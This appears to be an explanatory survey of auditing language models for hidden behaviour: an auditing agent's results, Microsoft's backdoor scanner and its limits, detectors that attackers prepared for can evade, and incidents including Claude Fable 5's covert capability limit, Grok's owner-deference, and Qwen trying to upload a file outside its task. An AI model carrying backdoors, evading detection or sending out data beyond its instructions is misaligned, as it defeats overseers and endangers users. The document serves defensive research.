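1. The agent receives instructions saying that someone has planted a behaviour in the model and that its task is to find it.
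2. It investigates through ordinary chat, usually with one extra tool, until it has written 25,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).
3. It narrows its findings to at most ten guesses.
4. A second model compares the guesses with the true behaviour. The run is a success if any one of them captures it.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every model with each of 13 tool settings, for 896 runs per setting and more than 11,000 in all. None of the settings gave the agent the training data.

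| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, in batches | The model continues many fragments of plain text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | The model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | The model must begin its replies with chosen words | 51.6% |
| No extra tool | The agent sends messages and sets standing instructions | 35.5% |
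| The first three tools, one prompt at a time | As above, but the agent writes each prompt itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | The agent reads reports on 50 conversations that another automated auditor held with the model | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The agent compares normal replies with replies produced after a change to the model's internal activity that is meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

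In the batch versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at once and returns all the replies. The three batch tools performed best of the 13 settings, although they need no access to the model's weights. When the agent had to write the prompts one by one, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat.

These tools seem to work partly by making the model reproduce something like its training data. The model that favours Anthropic researchers is an example. Ordinary chat rarely exposed the favouritism, and none of the tools that inspect the model's internal activity helped. But when the model was made to write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. That led the agent to test how the model treated staff of different AI companies. With batch user sampling, the agent identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of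 the model and 14 of 16 on another.

### How much the training method matters

The average of 58.0% for batch text completion hides a large difference. On models trained on documents, the success rate was 86.6% with the weaker training against admissions and 82.6% with the stronger. Since each of the four training methods accounts for a quarter of the runs, the average on models trained on conversations must have been about 31%:

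(4 × 58.0 − 86.6 − 82.6) / 2 = 31.4

Sheshadri and colleagues point out that text completion matches the format of the documents. A model trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour is likely to produce similar text when given plain text to continue.

Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, the document-trained models with weaker training against admitting the planted behaviour. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on the hardest group, the conversation-trained models with stronger training against admitting it. On this hardest group, nine of the twelve tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

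The tools that inspect or alter internal activity followed the same pattern. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group but lowered it by almost four points on both groups with stronger training. An auditor doesn't know which group an unfamiliar model resembles, if any. All 56 models also come from narrow extra training on one base model, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such models may be easier to audit than ones whose unwanted behaviour emerged more diffusely.

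### Why a good tool may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent, by showing its output to a model and asking for ten guesses. Some tools did well in this test but failed to improve the agent's results, and the researchers give three reasons why.

The agent often left a useful tool alone. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never used it.

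Other tools distracted the agent. In runs where it read Petri's reports, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to test ideas from the reports. Petri helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. With it, the agent identified a tendency to agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without it, but identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37 of 64, compared with 60. Honesty steering did more harm because the steered models often reported faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated. A model's account of its own behaviour can therefore contain false admissions as well as false denials.

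Finally, the agent sometimes misread the evidence it had. Petri's reports accurately described how one model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but the agent took this for sycophancy and missed the planted behaviour.

### A behaviour that nobody planted

Sheshadri and colleagues found an unintended behaviour when they checked their own models. They scanned 11,060 transcripts of the agent's first investigations, and in about a fifth of them the model continued past the end of its reply and made up the user's next message. Nearly all of these cases came from models with the stronger training against admissions.

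The cause was an error in the data used for that training. On average, 11.2% of the examples had a user's message where the model's reply should have been. Sheshadri and colleagues corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. In a targeted test of the worst-affected model, the share of replies flagged for the fault fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining cases were false alarms.

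A description of the models published before this check would have been honest but incomplete. Having the data let them trace the fault, but they say their checks cannot rule out subtler side effects.

### Microsoft's scanner for open-weight models

Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has no training data to search. Microsoft's scanner tries to recover the relevant part of it from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, designed it for backdoors in which a fixed phrase switches the model to a different behaviour. It needs only the model's files and works in four steps:

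1. Give the model nothing but the text that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings.
2. Collect fragments that recur in the outputs.
3. Put each fragment in front of a few ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Take the ten best-scoring fragments and test whether any of them changes the model's replies substantially.

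The first step relies on language models' ability to memorise and reproduce pieces of their training text. The backdoored models reproduced the planted examples more exactly than the harmless ones. For the simpler of the two backdoors that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, 54% to 95% of the outputs contained the trigger, depending on the model family.

The score in the third step combines three signals:

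- **Attention.** A model's attention determines how strongly each part of the input influences the processing of the rest. With a trigger present, the other words in the prompt pay it almost no attention, as if the model were handling the trigger separately.
- **Entropy.** This measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. It equals −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possible token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits. If one has a probability of 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 0.24 bits. A trigger that forces a fixed reply causes a drop of this kind.
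- **Divergence.** With the trigger present, the words that the model would otherwise have written become unlikely.

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from a five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. This makes it easier to find than Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor, which nobody can activate without the secret key.

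Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves, and on 13 clean ones.

| Models | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a fixed reply | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Backdoor that makes the model write insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| Clean | 13 | 0 |

In the cases it missed, the scanner either failed to isolate the trigger from the outputs or did not rank it among the ten best fragments.

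These rates come from tests on many models and training settings but only two backdoors, which limits how far they generalise. All 41 models in the first row had the same trigger and the same hostile reply, and the six in the second row shared another trigger. The scanner does not need to know the trigger in advance, but its last step used one measure for fixed replies and another for insecure code. Someone might have to design a further measure to detect a different kind of behaviour.

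Microsoft described the false-positive rate as low when it announced the scanner. With no false alarms in 13 clean models, the 95% upper limit is

1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 21%

A false alarm rate of 21% would wrongly flag 2,100 models in a public collection of 10,000 clean ones. The true rate may be far lower, but 13 models are too few to show it.

Microsoft lists several limits. The scanner doesn't work on models that users can reach only through a developer's servers. It works best when the trigger produces a fixed reply, and it may miss other triggers, such as those that developers insert to identify copies of their models. Microsoft tested it only on text models of up to 14 billion parameters and recommends using it alongside other defences. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore text that nearly matches the trigger, which would remove one of the properties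 the scanner uses.

The researchers also ran two older detectors on their own models, and both detected a smaller share of the backdoors than the detectors' developers had reported. The researchers' scanner could also detect a smaller share on models that other people made.

### Other triggers and prepared attackers

Later tests support the warning about other kinds of trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's first step on a model whose trigger was any wording that expressed an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. The experiment used a single sampling setting and did not run the rest of the scanner.

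Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026, *Localize-and-Detect*) studied models that insert biased content whenever they perform a certain kind of task. They point out that methods for reconstructing a trigger phrase do not directly apply to such models, because there is no phrase to reconstruct.

Sun and colleagues' method compares a model with the base model it was made from. It first finds the tasks on which the two models' predictions differ most, then searches the replies for wording that recurs in the newer model's and never appears in the older model's. They report few false alarms on clean models and a detection rate that rises with the strength of the planted behaviour. But the auditor needs access to the base model and a list of tasks that includes the affected one. Sun and colleagues used a list of 141 tasks.

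Testing more candidate triggers helps only if the real one is among them. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen* and gave the auditor the weights and the behaviour to look for, but not the trigger. Three methods that search for a trigger by optimisation never found the planted one, and instead kept finding general-purpose strings that make a model stop refusing requests. A much simpler method, which tried candidates one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour, recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well.

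However, Hughes and colleagues had put the planted trigger on the list, along with about 24,000 random tokens. A real auditor could try every token on its own, but a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion possible two-token phrases and 33 trillion three-token ones. Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also found that some poisoned models became unusually easy to manipulate in general, which can be a warning sign even if the auditor never finds the trigger.

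Qin, Hua and colleagues got similar results with triggers defined by meaning, such as any indication that the year is 2028. Their tools, which examine a model's internal activity, recovered the triggers of simple demonstration backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

A detector's success rate also depends on whether the attacker knows about it. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that examines a model's weights without running the model. It found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but found none once the attacker had prepared for it. Khilar tried the second case on only a few models. Published detection rates usually come from tests against attackers who made no such preparations.

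### What a failed search shows

One reproducible example can prove that a hidden behaviour exists, but a search that finds nothing only lowers the probability that there is one. How far it does so depends on three numbers:

- p, the probability before the search that the model has a planted behaviour
- d, the probability that the search finds a planted behaviour if there is one
- f, the probability that the search raises a false alarm on a clean model

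By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a model has a planted behaviour after a search finds nothing is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that p is 10%, d is 60% and f is 10%. All three values are assumptions made for this example, not measurements. Among 1,000 such models, the expected results are:

| | Search raises an alarm | Search finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted behaviour | 60 | 40 | 100 |
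| Clean | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Of the 850 models that pass, 40 have a planted behaviour, or 4.7%, which is about half the initial 10%. A 60% detection rate is easily misread as meaning that a model that passes is 60% likely to be clean, or 40% likely to be compromised. If d were only 20%, 80 of the 890 models that passed would have a planted behaviour, or 9.0%, which is only slightly below the initial 10%.

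For a real model, none of the three numbers is known. Experiments with planted behaviours can't be used to estimate p, because the researchers decide how many models to tamper with. AuditBench can't be used to estimate f either, because all 56 of its models had a planted behaviour and the agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty as long as the tenth was right. If an auditor made ten guesses about a clean model and gave them equal weight, all ten would be false leads.

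The value of d is uncertain in both directions. The AuditBench agent knew that there was something to find, so it had a reason to keep looking when another auditor might have stopped. But it was a small model with a limited budget and no access to the training data, and a well-equipped human team might do much better. The rate also depends on the behaviour, and someone who wanted to hide one would choose a kind that is difficult to detect. With ordinary chat, the agent identified the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it identified opposition to AI regulation in only 1 of 16 runs on the easiest group of models.

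This variation also limits how much repeating a search helps. Suppose again that d is 60%, and that 100 models have a planted behaviour. If each search has a 60% chance of finding each behaviour, independently of earlier searches, then on average 40 models escape the first search and 16 escape both. But if the search always finds the same 60 behaviours and never finds the other 40, those 40 models will pass however often the auditor repeats it. AuditBench's results lie between these two cases. Trying a different method is therefore often more useful than repeating the same one. On the models that opposed AI regulation, for example, batch text completion raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 15 in 16.

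## Claude Fable 5, Grok and Qwen: what published materials revealed about released models

Auditors of released models have no deliberately planted behaviour to check their findings against. Between May 2025 and October 2026, unexpected behaviour in three released models became known. Anthropic had published a long system card for Claude Fable 5, xAI prompts for Grok, and Alibaba the weights of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

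### Claude Fable 5: a limit disclosed in the system card

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but it has more safeguards. Anthropic's launch post listed three areas in which automated classifiers would hand a request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one. Users would be told whenever this happened.

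The 319-page system card described a fourth safeguard. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the original text of section 1.5. Fable 5 would give less effective help with "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced large language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing chips for machine learning. It would not hand these requests to another model, and the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". The card named three possible methods:

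- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are patterns of numbers added to the model's internal activity while it works on a reply.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which the developer can then apply to selected requests.

Anthropic estimated in the original card that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It also expected little other effect on the model's behaviour, according to a longer excerpt quoted by thezvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

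The share of requests limited could have been much higher than average at the organisations affected. If all the limited requests came from the 0.1% of organisations, and these sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have limited 30% of their requests (0.03 / 0.1). If they sent 20 times the average, as heavy users of AI might, the share would have been 1.5%.

The launch post did not mention the hidden limit, although it referred readers to the card for the wider set of safeguards. The post said that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback to Opus 4.8, and that Fable 5 performed "effectively the same" as Mythos 5 in those sessions. Sessions with the hidden limit also involved no fallback, so they counted among the 95% even though Anthropic had deliberately made the model less effective in them. The claim of equal performance was therefore wrong for the few users the limit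 affected, though it was accurate for nearly all users.

### Anthropic's reasons and the criticism

Anthropic gave separate reasons for limiting this work and for hiding the limit. To explain the limit, Anthropic wrote in the card that recent models could speed up their own development, and that it was concerned about helping other developers build equally dangerous systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, but they would not stop companies willing to break them. Anthropic later added a national security reason. A spokesperson said the safeguards would keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to optimise their own chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

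Anthropic explained the secrecy only when it abandoned it. In a statement that Willison quotes, its ClaudeDevs account wrote that people can probe visible safeguards. Someone who sees a refusal can reword the request until it goes through, so a visible safeguard has to catch many variations and will also catch more innocent requests. Users can't tell when an invisible safeguard has been triggered, so Anthropic could target it narrowly and release the model sooner. But a researcher flagged by mistake wouldn't have been able to tell either, and so would have had no reason to complain. Anthropic would then have missed the reports it uses to correct such errors.

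Critics objected within hours of the release. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that they included safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, found it "appalling" to lose access to the best models without being told. *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, in his newsletter Interconnects, called the visible filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and described the hidden limit as the damaging part.

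Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai objected to the limit itself, under which Anthropic, the leading company, kept the full model while its competitors got a weaker one. He argued that if Anthropic wanted to slow AI development, it should stop using its own best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it, because the leader would then stop pulling ahead.

### The reversal and the revised card

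On 10 June, a day after the release, Anthropic said it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Requests about frontier model development would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would be notified. This met the objection to secrecy but not Howard's, since the restriction stayed in place. In the full statement, which frb reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, Anthropic warned that the visible version would wrongly flag more requests while the company improved it.

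The version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now on the company's site still has 9 June on its cover but opens with a change log. The entry for 11 June records that Anthropic replaced the description of the safeguard in section 1.5. In Anthropic's own apps, a request that triggers the safeguard now goes to Opus automatically, and the user sees which model answered. Developers who send such a request from their own programs get a refusal with a reason, and can choose to have Opus answer instead.

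The new section 1.5 omits the traffic estimate and the names of the three methods, and the change log does not mention their removal. Section 7.6, on the model's welfare, still says that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". A new reader can therefore learn that an earlier safeguard existed and roughly how it worked, but must rely on other people's quotations for the details. The revision made the card accurate about the current system but less complete about what users received in the first days.

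Fable 5 then became unavailable for an unrelated reason. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, after Amazon researchers reported a way around the model's cybersecurity safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

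### Whether outsiders could have found the limit

Someone testing Fable 5 with ordinary requests would probably not have noticed the safeguard. At a trigger rate of 0.03%, a random sample of 3,000 requests contains an average of 0.9 that trigger it and has a 41% chance of containing none. Even a request that did trigger it would have produced a normal-looking but somewhat worse reply.

A tester who already suspected a limit on AI research could have sent only requests of that kind. Suppose that the full model solves 60% of a set of such tasks and the limited model 50%. (Anthropic did not publish the size of the effect, so these numbers are invented.) To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need about

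(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.1² ≈ 384

tasks with the safeguard and as many without it. That number is manageable for a well-funded laboratory. The harder part is getting the results without the safeguard, because outsiders had no copy of the model that they knew to be unrestricted. Mythos 5 was available only to selected partners, and the launch post said merely that it lifted the safeguards "in some areas".

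Anthropic could make such comparisons easily. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming, its card reports scores of 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 84.3% for Fable 5, which fell back to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of trials. The visible safeguards probably explain most of this gap, and anyone who ran the test could see which trials they affected, but the hidden limit would have left no such record. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* argues that even visible safeguards prevent outsiders from measuring the model directly, because Anthropic can adjust them at any time, and earlier scores would then no longer describe the current system.

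Outsiders' one other option was to present the same task under different descriptions. A tester could ask for help with spreading a large calculation over thousands of processors, once as part of a weather simulation and once as part of training a language model. If the answers about language models were consistently worse across many such pairs, the tester would have good evidence of a difference in treatment. The test would not reveal the cause, since the model might simply have seen less of that subject in training. Road measurements of Volkswagen cars likewise did not establish the cause of the differences they showed before regulators got an admission.

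According to the card, early prototypes of the limit caused repeated reasoning failures that looked like distress, while the version Anthropic launched did not increase apparent distress. Outsiders might have noticed a model whose reasoning kept failing on one subject, but it would have been much harder for them to notice one that gave competent but weaker answers.

The public therefore learned of this hidden criterion because Anthropic disclosed it, and probably would not have learned of it that week otherwise. The episode is good evidence that system cards can contain unflattering information, but weaker evidence about what they leave out, since a developer that had decided not to mention such a limit would leave no sign of it in the card. Even a candid developer can describe only what it knows. In the card's section on government use, Anthropic says it is "difficult to fully rule out"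 backdoors that someone else planted in the model through its training data, although the company had seen no successful example.

### Grok: an unauthorised change to the prompt

Grok, developed by xAI, answers questions on X, a social network that belongs to the same group. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts about other subjects, including a baseball player's earnings. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, gave it a photograph from a dog show, asked "is this true?", and got an answer about South Africa. The similarity of the replies suggested that they came from an instruction in Grok's prompt. A tendency from training would more likely have appeared in only some conversations, and would not have started overnight.

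xAI had not published the prompt, so users could not check. The company confirmed the suspicion the next day in a statement on X. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, it said, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed xAI's review process. The company announced that it would publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site where developers share code, that employees would no longer be able to change the prompt without review, and that a team would monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

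The admission confirmed that there had been a hidden instruction, but it did not identify the person responsible or explain the motive. Outsiders have no independent evidence that the change was unauthorised. This was the second such incident. In February 2025 users got Grok to print its prompt and found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's founder, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had not asked for approval.

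Publishing the prompts made this kind of change easier to catch, because readers could compare each new version with the last. But a file on GitHub is only xAI's statement of what it sends to the model, and readers cannot use it to confirm what the running system receives. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. Readers of the repository had noticed a new line telling Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims, which xAI then deleted. On 12 July, xAI instead blamed outdated code, which it said had passed other instructions to the bot for 16 hours, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. If that is right, the current prompt in the repository did not contain all the instructions Grok was following.

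### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July 2025. Within two days, users reported that it looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. Simon Willison, the programmer who later quoted the Fable 5 card, tested this himself. He asked Grok 4 whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and requested a one-word answer. The interface displays the model's searches, and one of them looked for posts by Musk's account containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas". Grok then answered "Israel".

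Willison also got the model to print its prompt, which instructed Grok to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question and did not mention Musk. His best guess was that the behaviour was unintended, and that Grok looked for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had information that xAI had made it and that Musk owned xAI. Small changes in wording supported this explanation. He got a very different kind of reply when he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported.

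xAI gave much the same account on 15 July. It said the model reasoned that it had no opinions as an AI, but searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to align itself with the company. xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because it describes the steps the model wrote down but not why training made them likely. xAI may have trained Grok 4 on examples that rewarded agreement with Musk, or the model may have learned the habit from ordinary text in which employees defer to the owner. Either would produce the same searches. The training data could help distinguish between these causes, but xAI has not published it.

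A language model's reply depends on its weights as well as the text it receives. If two models get an identical prompt to consult a range of sources, one may search for newspapers and the other for its owner's posts, because training affects which sources they treat as relevant. A published prompt can be accurate, complete and current without revealing this difference. Finding it requires observing the model, as Willison did, and the list of searches made that much easier. If Grok 4 had learned Musk's opinions in training and repeated them without searching, the interface would have shown no sign of it.

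The same is true of the methods in Anthropic's original card. Of the three, only prompt modification would appear in a full copy of the text the model received, because steering vectors and fine-tuned weights leave the prompt unchanged.

### Qwen3.8-Flash-Next: an attempted upload

Alibaba published more about its model than either of the other two companies did about theirs. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August 2026 as an open-weight preview of the design behind its next generation, Qwen4, according to SemiAnalysis. The model has 176 billion parameters, including a large lookup table. Its model card, which is copied in Interfaze's *Qwen3.8 Flash Next*, covers details such as the choice of optimiser (the method that adjusts the weights during training) and links to a technical report.

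On 26 October 2026 the Canadian company Cohere reported that Alibaba's model had tried to send a test file to an Alibaba Cloud storage server in Beijing, according to CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test*. Cohere had asked the model, working as an agent that can run commands, to write a rule for detecting malicious file downloads. The model instead examined the machine it was running on and tried to send the file, although it had written in its reasoning that it would not use external tools. The attempt failed because Cohere's test environment had no internet connection, but the company said it could have succeeded on an ordinary developer's laptop.

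Cohere put the rate at fewer than one in 100,000 actions across its tests. At one in 100,000, there would be about 100 attempts a week on a service handling 10 million actions a week. A business that tested the model for 10,000 actions before adopting it would have about a 90% chance of seeing no attempts. It would need about 300,000 actions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Cohere has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells AI models to governments and businesses that do not want to depend on foreign suppliers. But after developers asked for more evidence, it published the raw records of its tests and a script for reproducing the behaviour, according to The Indian Express. Because the model is open-weight, anyone can run that script on the same weights. Nobody could repeat tests of Fable 5's original safeguard after Anthropic replaced it.

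Alibaba was not immediately available for comment. Press reports from that week contain no later reply from the company and no mention of anyone independently reproducing the original, unassisted attempt.

### The objection to Cohere's method

To investigate the cause, Cohere gave the model the start of a network command and let it write the rest. The model filled in web addresses, some belonging to Alibaba's servers in China. Critics said the test steered the model towards the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurs. Cohere replied that the original attempt had happened without such prompting, as IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* reports.

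Both sides have a point, because there are two different probabilities involved:

P(upload to Alibaba) = P(model starts an upload command) × P(it names an Alibaba server, once it has started one)

Cohere's follow-up test estimates only the second factor. As an invented example, suppose the model names an Alibaba server in 30% of completed commands but starts such a command unprompted in one of 50,000 actions. The rate of attempts is then 0.3 / 50,000, or about one in 167,000. Someone who read only the 30% figure would greatly overestimate the danger to users. The follow-up test is still useful for learning where the addresses come from, because waiting for spontaneous attempts would give a tester very few to study.

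A tester who has the weights can go further, because a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester can take one of Cohere's recorded sessions, stop just before the upload, and calculate how likely the model was to write that address. If the address consists of three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the chance of the whole address is their product, 0.09. The tester can then change one detail of the session at a time, such as the language, the task or the name of the machine, and see how the probability changes. The tester doesn't have to wait for the model to produce the address by chance, but this method covers only the situations the tester thinks to try.

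### Backdoor or training habit

There are two main explanations for the attempt. One is that somebody trained the model to send data to China under certain conditions. The other, which most outside researchers seem to prefer, is that the attempt was an unintended result of training. Developers train agents on thousands of simulated tasks and reward them for finishing. If many of Alibaba's simulations stored files on the company's own cloud servers, the model could have learned to save files there, and might occasionally do so when nobody asked it to. Ivan Zhang, a Cohere co-founder, told TechCrunch that his company had seen odd behaviour in its own models' records, and that it was "really hard to assign intention or motivation".

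Several kinds of evidence could help to separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | More likely with a backdoor | More likely with a training habit |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | One working address recurs, and its owner collects what arrives | Addresses vary, do not exist or match ones from training tasks |
| Content | Passwords, documents or other private data | Placeholder text, or the file that the task produced |
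| Conditions | Attempts become much more common with a particular phrase or kind of user | Attempts become more common as the task resembles a training task |
| Training data | Examples that reward sending out a user's data | Ordinary tasks that save their results to Alibaba's cloud |
| Internal records | A request for the behaviour | A note about addresses that nobody removed |

Outsiders can investigate the first three rows, and their findings so far fit a habit better than a backdoor. Qwen tried to send a test string, not private data. One reviewer who had been sceptical of Cohere's claims studied the published records and concluded that Qwen can clearly invent suspicious web addresses, but found no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor or that the model was deliberately concealing its intentions. Invented addresses would be of little use to a spy, because the data must reach a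 real destination.

This evidence is not conclusive. A spy's program might also send a harmless string first to test the connection, and the low rate is consistent with a backdoor whose trigger hardly ever occurred in Cohere's tests. The contradiction between the model's reasoning and its action is only weak evidence of deception, because a model can fail to follow its written plan for many reasons.

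Only Alibaba can supply the last two rows. If it published the simulated tasks and they contained the same kind of storage address, the habit would become by far the simpler explanation. But a developer who wanted a deniable backdoor could in principle have written the tasks for that purpose, so ruling out intent would also require internal records like those investigators obtained from Volkswagen and its supplier. Cohere says it cannot tell whether the behaviour was deliberate.

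A business that downloads Qwen's weights knows exactly which model it is running and can be sure that nobody will change it later, which the other two cases left uncertain. But Alibaba's customers had the complete model for about two months before Cohere's report, and having the weights had not revealed to them that it might try to contact Beijing.

Customers can prevent these uploads without knowing their cause by blocking the model's outgoing connections, as Cohere's test environment did. This works because uploads have to pass through a network that the customer controls. It would not stop a model that responded to a trigger by writing insecure code, since the customer would install that code themselves.

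## Cryptographic proofs of how a model was trained and which model is running

Users of Claude Fable 5 and Grok could not check which model or prompt was answering them. Businesses that downloaded Qwen's weights knew exactly which model they had, but not how Alibaba had trained it. If a developer cooperates, cryptographic methods can fill some of these gaps. They support three separate claims:

| Claim | Method | What it relies on |
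|---|---|---|
| This is the model that the auditors examined | Commitment | A sound hash function |
| This is the model now answering | Attestation | The makers of the hardware |
| This model came from the stated data and procedure | Proof of training | A verifier who sees everything, or a zero-knowledge proof |

### Hashes and commitments

A developer can identify the model that auditors examined by publishing a hash of its weights. At two bytes per weight, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes, but its SHA-256 hash is 64 characters long. Anyone who later gets a copy of the weights can hash it and compare the result with the published hash, as with reproducible builds.

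A hash hides its input only if nobody can guess the input. Suppose a developer wants to commit to a secret digit, 4, and reveal it next month.

| Text | Start of its SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| 3 | 4e07408562bedb8b |
| 4 | 4b227777d4dd1fc6 |
| 42 | 73475cb40a568e8d |

If the developer publishes the second hash, they can't later claim that the digit was 3. But a reader can discover the secret by hashing all ten digits. To make this harder, the developer adds a random digit, say 2, and publishes the hash of 42, so the reader has 100 possibilities to try. Real commitments add a random number at least 128 bits long, which makes guessing infeasible. To open the commitment, the developer reveals the secret and the random number, and anyone can recompute the hash.

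A commitment does not show what a server is running. If xAI had published a dated hash of every Grok prompt, readers could have confirmed that nobody had altered the published prompts afterwards. But they could not have told whether the servers were using one of those prompts in July 2025, when xAI blamed outdated code for Grok's antisemitic posts.

### Attestation in Apple's Private Cloud Compute

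An attestation is a statement signed by hardware about which program is running on it. Apple uses attestation in Private Cloud Compute (PCC), a service it introduced in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the original design, which runs on Apple's own chips. In outline, it works like this:

1. Apple records hashes of all the code in each release, called measurements, in a public log. It can add entries but cannot remove one without detection.
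2. When a server starts, a security component called the Secure Enclave loads a list of the code that Apple has approved for that server. Nobody can add to the list while the server is running.
3. The server provides a signed statement of its measurements and a public key for encrypting requests.
4. The user's device checks that the server has a valid certificate and that its measurements match a release in the log.
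5. If both checks succeed, the device encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it.

Apple also promises to publish the software, including the operating system and applications, so that researchers can compare it with the log. They can run it on a Mac in a simulated server. AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe* reports rewards of up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days after the log entry to publish a release, and during that time phones may send data to software that no outsider has inspected. Because of the log, researchers would notice if Apple later gave them a different program.

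The user's device cannot inspect the chip that signs the statement. Apple says it photographs each server's components in high resolution before sealing it, and checks the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. It then issues a certificate for the server's keys. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) objected that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys. Apple could certify a machine that signs false measurements. Users who rely on a report published by Apple (2026) are trusting an audit rather than a cryptographic proof. In that report, Ernst & Young examined Apple's account of its controls over the system that provisions these servers, for the year to April 2026.

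In June 2026 Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the new servers use Nvidia graphics processors, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip, and Apple records the hardware in a ledger to which it can only add entries.

The entries are cryptographically verifiable. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reported that attestation depends on at least two independent vendors for components that an attacker could exploit to extract users' data. One vendor's stolen key would therefore not be enough to fake the attestation. MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) noted that some protections were not yet in place at the announcement and that Apple planned to add them during testing.

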